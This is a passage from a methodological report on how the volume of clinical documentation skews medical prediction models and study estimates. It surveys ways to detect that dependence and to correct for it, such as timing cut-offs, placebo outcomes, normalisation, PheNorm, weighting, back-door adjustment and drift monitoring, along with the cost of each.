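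Tuttle and colleagues made this kind of comparison for version 2. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, which for patients with sepsis had to come from the eight hours before onset. It averaged 0.62 when they compared patients hour by hour after admission.

Version 2 of the sepsis model has performed better than version 1 before clinicians recognize sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before sepsis and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for their main definition of sepsis did not decrease when they used only scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to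 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

The lack of a decrease before cultures or antibiotics is weaker evidence than it seems. Dutta and colleagues set the onset of sepsis at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so their ordinary analysis already excluded nearly all scores after that point. Lactate is a more informative cut-off because it is not part of that definition.

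Staff may also suspect sepsis before they order anything. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Developers should therefore try several cut-off times, some of them hours before the first order.

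### 8. Try an outcome that volume should not predict

One test uses the same records, time window and inputs but replaces the outcome with one that has little to do with illness. For a basic check, the outcome can be whether a patient was born on an odd or even date. A length-only baseline should then have an AUROC of about 0.5, and a clearly higher figure would point to an error in the data or code.

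A more informative outcome to test is an administrative event, such as a correction to the patient's address in the following month. If note length predicts address corrections about as well as it predicts death, length probably reflects contact with the hospital, or the habits of particular wards, more than the patient's risk of dying.

Few outcomes are completely unrelated to health. Someone who becomes frail, for example, may change address to live with a relative. A result of 0.5 also does not rule out dependence on record volume, because a documentation habit that affects only seriously ill patients could distort predictions of death without affecting predictions of address changes.

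### 9. Test where documentation practice differs

Evaluators can test the model, without retraining it, on records from another hospital or from the same hospital before and after a template change. They can check the AUROC and compare predicted with actual risk in each band of record length. If the model overestimates risk wherever staff write more about similar patients, it probably depends on record volume.

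Comparing hospitals can show whether a model depends on record volume only if their documentation differs. The two hospitals in *eCREAM-MedCorpus: A Large-Scale Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* have broadly similar median note lengths within most categories, but one hospital has no notes in three of the 12 categories. Comparing them would be a weak test of a model that depends on the length of each note and a stronger test of one that depends on the number of notes.

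Patients and local versions of a model also differ between sites. In the evaluation by Wong and colleagues, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82, where the median patient had 93 scores, to 0.92, where the median patient had 11. The number of scores could explain this difference, but sepsis was also more common and started later at the hospitals with many scores, and every system had adjusted the model to its own data. A template change at one hospital is easier to interpret, provided the patients stay similar.

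### Retraining with more or less information about length

A more demanding method changes how much a model can learn about a suspected shortcut. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed it for medical images in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They trained models to detect a condition on chest X-rays and, as a second task, to predict the patient's age. By changing the strength and direction of the training signal from the age task, they produced 125 models that held different amounts of information about age. They concluded that age was acting as a shortcut if models with more of this information also had larger differences in error rates between ages.

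The method was checked on data with a known problem. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between age information and unfairness was weak in the original data (magnitude 0.22), strong when the age difference between patients with and without the condition was deliberately increased (0.67), and not significant when the ages were balanced.

The amount of information a model held about age did not by itself show whether the model used it. Models with similar amounts had an average performance gap of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data. Researchers commonly check a model by trying to predict a patient characteristic from its internal representation. In *What's in a Note?*, Boag, Doss and colleagues predicted how long patients stayed in intensive care from several representations of their notes. A developer could test for record length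 in the same way, but success would show only that the information was available to the model.

A developer could adapt the method of Brown and colleagues by making record length the second prediction task, then checking whether adding text to a record changes the predictions more in models that contain more information about length. This test requires training many models, so a hospital that buys a finished product cannot run it.

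### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, has no item on record volume, but several of its requirements would help readers detect whether a model depends on it. According to *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), researchers should measure each predictor no later than the moment the model is intended to be used, and explain how and when they measured it. They should also describe how they prepared the data, which would cover truncation and the removal of duplicate text. In some cases they may need to confirm that no predictor is a proxy for the outcome.

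Under the guideline, researchers should also report performance in key subgroups, which could include people with short and long records. When they evaluate a model on new data, they should compare the distribution of important predictors with that in the development data. If they examine differences between hospitals, they should report those too. In one completed form, *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, the items on predictor distributions and differences between sites are both marked "Not applicable". That may be correct for that study, but readers then lack two of the comparisons most likely to reveal a change in documentation practice.

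PROBAST is a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies. An updated version, PROBAST+AI, has 16 questions about developing a model and 18 about evaluating one. *Supplementary material 3 PROBAST (prediction model risk of bias assessment tool) statement* reproduces the 2019 questions, which include whether every predictor is available when the model is meant to be used and whether the outcome's definition excludes the predictors. A note count taken after the prediction time would fail the availability question, but one taken just before it would pass, even if the model did little more than measure how much staff had written.

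## Ways to correct for record volume and what each costs

A developer who finds that a model depends on record volume can change the training records, how their contents are counted in the features, the fitting method, or how the model turns a record into a prediction. Illness and documentation practice both affect word count, so correcting for one usually also removes some of the effect of the other.

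### Choosing which records to use

The simplest correction is to use records from an equal time window for every person, ending at a fixed prediction time, which also guards against leakage. This does not correct for differences in how much staff write per hour. If the window is the first 24 hours in hospital, staff must also wait 24 hours for a prediction, and the model cannot cover anyone who dies or goes home before then.

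Outpatient records have no admission date to mark the start of observation. Goldstein (2019), in *Design Considerations for Running Health System Based Trials*, suggests using a "burn-in" period to establish who is eligible, and requiring a certain number of primary care appointments. But requiring a minimum number of appointments selects people by record volume, which, as Rusanov and colleagues warned, favours sick patients. Harvard Medical School's *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records* describes the same problem at seven institutions, where filtering for "complete" data greatly reduced the sample and selected sicker patients who sought care more often.

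Developers can also match people who had the outcome with people who didn't but whose records are of similar length. In the invented hospital of 1,000 patients, a developer could take all 100 who died and pair each with a survivor whose notes are in the same length group. Half of the sampled patients in each group would then have died, so length group would no longer predict death in this sample.

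This uses only 200 of the 1,000 patients, and the model will predict an average risk of 50% instead of 10%. The usual correction is

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds − ln[ (s / (1 − s)) / (p / (1 − p)) ]

where s is the share with the outcome in the sample and p is the share in the hospital. Here it subtracts ln 9, or about 2.2.

Even then, the risks are slightly wrong. The developer needs 60 survivors with long notes, many of whom are severely ill, so 22% of the chosen survivors are severely ill, compared with 16% of all survivors. A model that uses only severity would give severely ill patients a corrected risk of 23%, although 30% of them die. Weighting the survivors back to their true proportions would fix this, but it would also restore the association between length and death.

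### Changing how features count

Rates per day remove the effect of length of stay from a count, but they are unreliable early on. Six entries in the first three hours amount to 48 a day, which may only reflect the paperwork of admission. If 20 entries a day is typical, a developer can add one typical day to everyone's record:

smoothed rate = (entries + 20) / (days + 1)

This gives a rate of 23 a day after those three hours, and 45 a day after ten days at the same pace. The drawback is that the rate responds more slowly when staff actually start checking a patient more often.

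The equivalent correction for words divides each word's count by the length of the text. This cancels the effect of pasted duplicates, but it can make facts in long records count for too little. If "metastatic" appears once in a 200-word note and once in a 1,000-word note, it makes up 0.5% of the first and 0.1% of the second, although the cancer has spread in both patients. A compromise is to divide by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the word's weight differs between the two notes by a factor of 2.2 instead of 5.

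Removing duplicated text shortens records without diluting what is left. TRACE, the software that Cahoon and colleagues tested on several prediction tasks, finds duplicated text in two ways. The first uses data stored by the record software to identify which templates and earlier notes a note drew on, then finds the matching passages. The second works without that data, treating a passage as template text if it appears in the records of more than five patients, and as copied if it appears more than once in the same patient's record.

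TRACE removed 47.3% of the text from the full records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the passages it identified as template text and judged only 0.3% to 6.6% of the characters to be the note's author's own writing. Cahoon and colleagues project that, at one query per visit, a large hospital would save $1.00 million to $13.58 million in language model fees over three years, so this correction may pay for itself.

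Removing repeated text with TRACE loses context. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) points out that repetition may indicate an ongoing condition. If staff described a wound in the same words every day for a month, the description remains only on day one after TRACE, and a model that reads only the most recent text may miss it.

### Thresholds that rise with the number of sentences

An any-mention feature needs one flagged sentence however long the record is. A developer who knows the classifier's false-flag rate f can instead require k flags, choosing the smallest k for which

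P(at least k false flags among n sentences) ≤ 5%

With f = 0.001 and independent errors, k is 2 for a record of 200 sentences and 4 for one of 1,000. These thresholds would misclassify about 2% of people who are not lonely at either length, while the any-mention rule would misclassify 18% at 200 sentences and 63% at 1,000.

The higher threshold misses more people who are lonely. Suppose a lonely person's record has three sentences about loneliness, and the classifier has a 0.87 probability of flagging each one. The rule identifies 96% of such people if their records have 200 sentences but only 50% if they have 1,000, because three correct flags then don't reach the threshold unless there is also a false one. The rule works well only if longer records also contain more genuine mentions. A better classifier reduces both kinds of error, and at f = 0.0001 the threshold would be 2 even for 1,000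 sentences.

### PheNorm

Phenotyping means working out from a record whether a patient has a particular disease. PheNorm does this without charts that experts have labelled. Patients with more notes tend to collect more diagnosis codes whether or not they have the disease, so PheNorm replaces the number of codes for it, S, with

z = ln(1 + S) − a × ln(1 + N)

where N is the number of notes. This is the logarithm of (1 + S) divided by (1 + N) to the power a, so it is again a partial normalisation.

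The choice of *a* can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose one has 4 codes and 20 notes, and another has 9 codes and 90 notes. With *a* = 0, which ignores the notes, they score 1.61 and 2.30. With *a* = 0.5, their scores are nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.05. With *a* = 1, they score −1.44 and −2.21, so the patient with more codes looks less likely to have the disease.

PheNorm has no labels for checking which value of a is most accurate, so it assumes that z follows two overlapping normal curves, one for patients with the disease and one for everyone else. It picks the a that makes the data fit that shape best. It does the same for mentions of the disease in the notes and for codes and mentions combined. A regression then combines each of these with other features. During fitting, PheNorm randomly replaces some values with their average so that the result does not depend too heavily on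 one count. It then uses the two curves to convert each score into a probability.

*Enabling phenotypic big data with PheNorm* (2018) reports AUROCs of 0.90 for coronary artery disease, 0.94 for rheumatoid arthritis, 0.95 for Crohn's disease and 0.94 for ulcerative colitis. These did not differ significantly from the AUROCs of models trained on 100 to 300 labelled charts. These figures are for the whole algorithm, so they do not show how much dividing by note count contributed.

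PheNorm is less dependable for rare conditions. Hong, Nelson and Williamson (2026) tested it on simulated patients in *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings*. Its AUROC was 1.00 in the easiest simulation, but every patient there had one note, so there was no difference in volume to correct. The standard version had an AUROC of 0.86 in the most realistic simulation, where 5% of patients had the condition and the codes were informative. Changing only the starting value for the spread of the two curves raised it to 0.94.

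The probabilities were much worse than the rankings. Their mean squared error against the true probabilities was 0.45 for the standard version and 0.14 for the other version. Giving every patient a probability of 5% would have produced an error below 0.05. A researcher could use these scores to decide which charts to read first, but not as estimates of each patient's risk.

Subtracting the note count also removes part of the evidence for any disease that generates notes, such as diabetes, with its regular check-ups. *Quantitative disease risk scores from EHR* uses the same formula but replaces the number of notes with the number of different ages at which the patient received a diagnosis code. This count measures how long someone has been in contact with the health system, and a new note template would not change it.

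### Putting volume in the model

Sisk and colleagues found 36 articles with methods for using informative presence or observation in prediction. Of these, 24 used an indicator for missing data or a summary such as a count. These predictors are simple to add and easy to explain, but the review found no guidance on which summary to choose. Using a plain count also means that each extra entry changes the log-odds by the same amount, so the logarithm of the count or a flexible curve is often safer.

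In studies of risk factors, a volume covariate means that researchers compare people with equally full records. Goldstein's slides give the results of a study of Duke University patients, first published in 2016, on the association between weight loss and depression:

| Adjusted for | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic characteristics | 3.98 | 3.81 to 4.17 |
| Also other illnesses | 2.82 | 2.69 to 2.96 |
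| Also number of encounters | 2.37 | 2.26 to 2.50 |
| Also both | 2.30 | 2.18 to 2.42 |

Patients with recorded depression had a median of 38 encounters, compared with 6 for other patients. For recorded weight loss, the medians were 45 and 7. The records captured an estimated 56.3% of depression cases and 9.3% of weight loss cases, so each extra encounter was another chance to record a condition that had been missed.

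The study also used simulations to test when this inflates an association. According to Healthcare Economist, the risk arises when records often miss a condition, and it grows when the condition also leads to more encounters. Controlling for the number of encounters can remove the bias and makes the most difference for conditions that records capture poorly.

Unrelated conditions can look associated when some people have more visits than others, but the association weakens as the chance of recording a condition at each visit rises. Suppose half of people have 5 visits and half have 40, and two unrelated conditions each affect 20% of both groups. If a condition has a 5% chance of being recorded at each visit, the recorded conditions have an odds ratio of 1.48. If the chance is 20%, the odds ratio is 1.06, because most people with a condition have it on file. Among people with the same number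 of visits, the odds ratio is 1 in both cases.

Dividing records into bands by length, like the three bands of text volume in the London care home study, avoids assuming any particular curve but leaves differences in length within each band. Sisk and colleagues also describe pattern-specific models, which fit a separate model for each combination of available data, such as one for patients with a bilirubin result and one for those without. Missing test results then don't have to be filled in. But ten tests that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, most of which will have few patients.

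### Weighting by the chance of being observed

Weighting corrects for who gets into the data. Each person's weight is

w = 1 / P(observed | what is known about the person)

Suppose 500 people are well and have a 10% chance of a blood test, while 500 are unwell and have a 50% chance. The results will come from 50 well and 250 unwell people. Weighting the well results by 10 and the unwell results by 2 restores the true balance, but because each well result then stands for ten people, the 300 results give only about as much precision as 167 unweighted ones.

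The weights are only as good as the information about why people were observed. They cannot account for unrecorded reasons, such as a worry that a nurse never wrote down. *Estimation of marginal structural models under irregular visits and unmeasured confounder* applies a version of this method with calibrated weights to diabetes patients in Toronto primary care whose visits follow no fixed schedule.

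Vader notes in *Informed presence in electronic health record data* that uncorrected estimates may be too high or too low. In *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, the association between asthma and diabetes was inflated, and a causal inference approach brought it closer to the survey benchmark than missing-data methods did.

### Joint models of health and observation

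A joint model treats the patient's health, the outcome and the recording as three linked processes. One version that Sisk and colleagues describe has the form

measured value = α0 + α1Z + α2t + U

log-odds of the outcome = β1Z + β2U + β3V

log-odds of a measurement at time j = δ0U + V + δ1R + δ2Z

where Z is an ordinary predictor such as age, t is time, and R shows whether staff took the previous measurement. If the test is bilirubin, U is how far a patient's level tends to run above or below what age and time would predict. V is how readily staff test that patient for reasons unrelated to the level.

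This can in principle separate illness from habit. Frequent testing raises the estimate of U through δ0, and so affects the predicted risk. If developers believe V is only local custom, they can set β3 to zero to remove its direct effect on the prediction. But V also reflects a doctor's concern about anything other than bilirubin, and the model assumes that U and V are unrelated.

Joint models take a lot of computing power, and users may struggle to interpret U and V. Sisk and colleagues cite two empirical comparisons of methods for repeated measurements, in which joint models predicted little better than simple summaries. One weakness of the simple summaries is that a total count hides a sudden increase in monitoring. Another approach therefore models the rate of measurement at time t as

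λ(t) = λ0 + α × Σ exp(−β(t − tm))

where tm are the times of recent measurements, and λ0, α and β depend on the patient's unobserved clinical state. Each measurement temporarily raises the expected rate of further ones, and the pattern helps the model infer whether the patient is deteriorating.

### Averaging over volume at prediction time

If a developer leaves volume out of a model, words that are common in long notes can still stand in for it. Back-door adjustment, a method from causal inference, deals with this by including the unwanted variable during training and then averaging over it:

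P(outcome | text) = Σ P(outcome | text, v) × P(v)

where v is a level of volume and P(v) is the share of training patients at that level. For each new patient, the model calculates the risk as if the record were short, medium and long, then takes the weighted average.

Suppose a model starts from a log-odds of −2 at 400 words and adds 0.5 for each doubling. It would give a patient with 1,600 words a risk of 27%. If a third of training patients had 200 words, a third 400 and a third 800, the patient's risks calculated at those lengths would be 7.6%, 11.9% and 18.2%, which average 12.6%. If the record is long because of a new template, the average is a better estimate than 27%. If it is long because the patient is very ill and the other features do not reflect that, the average underestimates the risk.

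Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, tested the method on detecting drug abuse in the social history sections of notes from two sources, with the source as v. In the training data, 50% of notes from a Seattle medical centre were positive, compared with 20% from the Boston intensive care database. The researchers then changed this balance in the test data.

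When a larger share of the positive notes came from Boston than in training, the adjusted model's area under the precision-recall curve was up to 0.02 to 0.04 higher than an ordinary model's with simple word features, and up to 0.04 to 0.06 higher with a language model's text representations. When a larger share came from Seattle, which strengthened the pattern seen in training, the adjusted model did worse by 0.01 to 0.02 because it ignored a cue that was still predictive.

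To correct for record length, developers should combine averaging with normalised features, because the averaging formula replaces only the separate volume variable and raw word counts would still rise with every pasted note. Developers also need to have measured volume in training, which is easy for length. When the unwanted variable is harder to observe, *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) describes first predicting it with a separate classifier.

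### Penalties for scores that depend on volume

A penalty adds a second term to what the fitting procedure tries to minimise:

total loss = prediction error + λ × dependence on volume

A larger penalty weight λ makes the model less sensitive to record volume and usually less accurate on the original data. Some penalties measure how much the model's internal representations differ between groups. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the group from those representations, and it raises the main model's loss when the prediction is correct.

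*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on clinical and other text. In training, the outcome was four times as common in one source as in the other, and the main test reversed that ratio. The table shows each model's accuracy in the group it handled worst.

| Training method | Drug abuse in notes | Death, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 |
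| Repeating examples from rarer combinations | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Discarding examples from commoner combinations | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Blending selected examples (LISA) | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Penalty for unstable relationships (IRM) | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Penalty for different representations (MMD) | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Adversarial training (DANN) | 0.85 | 0.36 |

Balancing the training data did best or joint best in both tasks, while the penalties and adversarial training added little. The results for death are poor with every method. Results also varied between repeated runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.06 for the methods shown. The main comparison leaves out back-door adjustment, so it does not show whether that method would have done better than balancing.

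None of these experiments used record length. Tan and colleagues studied binary variables and say that removing the effect of continuous variables is an open problem, so a developer might have to group records as either long or short.

Many of the penalties aim for scores that are unrelated to the unwanted variable among people with the same outcome. In the invented hospital, a model that uses only true severity does not meet this goal. Among patients who died, its average predicted risk is 25% for those with long notes and 12.5% for those with short notes, because more of those with long notes were severely ill. The penalty would therefore push the model to use severity less.

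A more targeted penalty compares each record x with a copy x′ that has neutral or repeated text added:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (score(x) − score(x′))²

The severity model would incur no penalty here, because padding a record does not change the patient's severity. But this method makes a model insensitive only to the kinds of padding the developer thought to include.

### When adjustment does harm

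In a study of a risk factor, adjusting for record volume can create an association between the risk factor and the outcome if both generate records, which makes volume a collider. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives an example with 10,000 imaginary patients in whom gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated (risk ratio 1.0). Both diseases send people to a rheumatology clinic, and among the clinic's 1,427 patients the risk ratio is 0.11, as if gout protected against rheumatoid arthritis.

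Hidden causes can produce this too, a problem known as M bias. Suppose anxiety makes people feel lonely and see doctors more often, while undiagnosed heart disease makes people see doctors more often and die sooner. Among people with the same number of visits, those who are not anxious are more likely to have heart disease, because anxiety does not explain their visits. Loneliness would then appear to protect against death.

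This bias is often small. In the simulations in *Implications of m bias in epidemiologic studies* (2012), it ranged from −2% to −5% in realistic scenarios, while failing to adjust for a variable that was also a confounder could cause more than 20% bias. M bias mattered mainly when the hidden causes were very strongly linked to the variable, with relative risks above 8. The depression figures, a median of 38 encounters against 6, suggest that record volume can be strongly linked to illness, so the bias may not always be negligible.

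*Leveraging health records to identify diagnoses associated with recurrent pregnancy loss* shows that the effect of adjusting for record volume can vary by hospital. Controlling for the number of visits weakened the associations between diagnoses and recurrent pregnancy loss more at Stanford than at UCSF. At Stanford, the median number of visits was 31 for patients with recurrent pregnancy loss and 14 for the comparison group, while at UCSF the medians were 42.5 and 41. The researchers left this adjustment out of their main results because visits could be either a cause or a consequence of many of the diagnoses.

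In prediction, the main harm is lost information about severity. How much is lost depends on what else is on file. The table gives the AUROC for death in the invented hospital, with and without note length:

| Severely ill patients identified elsewhere in the record | With note length | Without note length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| A random half | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| All | 0.72 | 0.72 |

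If the record identifies every severely ill patient, the model ranks patients just as well after length is removed. If it identifies none, the model cannot rank patients at all without length. A hospital with good vital-sign and laboratory data is probably closer to the first case, and a social care department that relies on free text is probably closer to the second.

Finally, an adjustment can fail because charting changes, sometimes in response to the model itself, as Groenwold warned. One remedy is to measure each record against recent local practice:

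relative volume = ln(words in this record) − ln(median words on the same ward in the past three months)

If a template makes every note 60% longer, this value returns to normal once the three months contain only notes written with the template. But it also returns to normal if an epidemic makes every patient on the ward sicker and staff write 60% more about all of them.

### Choosing by purpose

To explain a risk factor, researchers should first determine whether the record volume built up before or after it appeared. Volume from before the risk factor cannot be a consequence of it, so it is usually the safer control, although M bias remains possible. When the timing is unclear, as in the pregnancy study, researchers can report the estimate with and without adjustment for volume. If the two estimates lead to different conclusions, the records may not be enough to answer the question.

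The case for keeping record volume is strongest when a model serves one hospital with stable charting. Volume should be an explicit variable with a visible weight, so that staff can see how much it contributes to a score and developers can revise it or average over it when charting changes. Normalising the model's other features for length helps keep length from also affecting the score through the text features, where it would be harder to see.

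The hospital then has to monitor volume itself. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that the average AUROC of models at two German hospitals fell only from 94.8% on past data to 94.2% in live use. That is reassuring about ranking but not about calibration. One measure of change in the distribution is the population stability index:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

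If the shares of short, medium and long records move from a third each to 20%, 30% and 50%, the population stability index is 0.14. Credit analysts use this index widely. They often investigate values above 0.1 and treat 0.25 as a major change. Calculating it separately for each ward and level of urgency helps distinguish a new template from sicker patients. The CONCERN system's emails about unusual data volumes serve a similar purpose. An alert should lead to a calibration check in each band of record length, followed by refitting if necessary.

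If a model will be used at several sites, the weight it gives to record volume is among the parts least likely to transfer. Developers can balance volume and outcome in the training data, or average over volume, but either method slightly lowers accuracy at the original hospital. Tan and colleagues recommend stress-testing the model before deployment by varying the link between the unwanted variable and the outcome and plotting the model's performance. In their clinical and hate-speech data, performance declined almost linearly (R² of 0.86 to 0.97), so a new site could use the plot to estimate performance from its own data. Each site would still need to recalibrate the model on local outcomes.

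Allocating services needs the most caution, because an error in the score changes who gets help. Suppose two people have the same needs, but one person's worker writes 600 more sentences. If each sentence multiplies the odds by 1.0008, the illustrative figure for the London care home data, a predicted risk of 20% for the person with the shorter record corresponds to 29% for the other. A council could average over volume when it ranks people and treat a very thin record as a reason to arrange a new assessment, not as evidence of low risk. If long records reflect complicated cases, averaging would move some of those people down the list. The council could measure this effect by having staff who have not seen the scores assess a random sample of people with short and long records.
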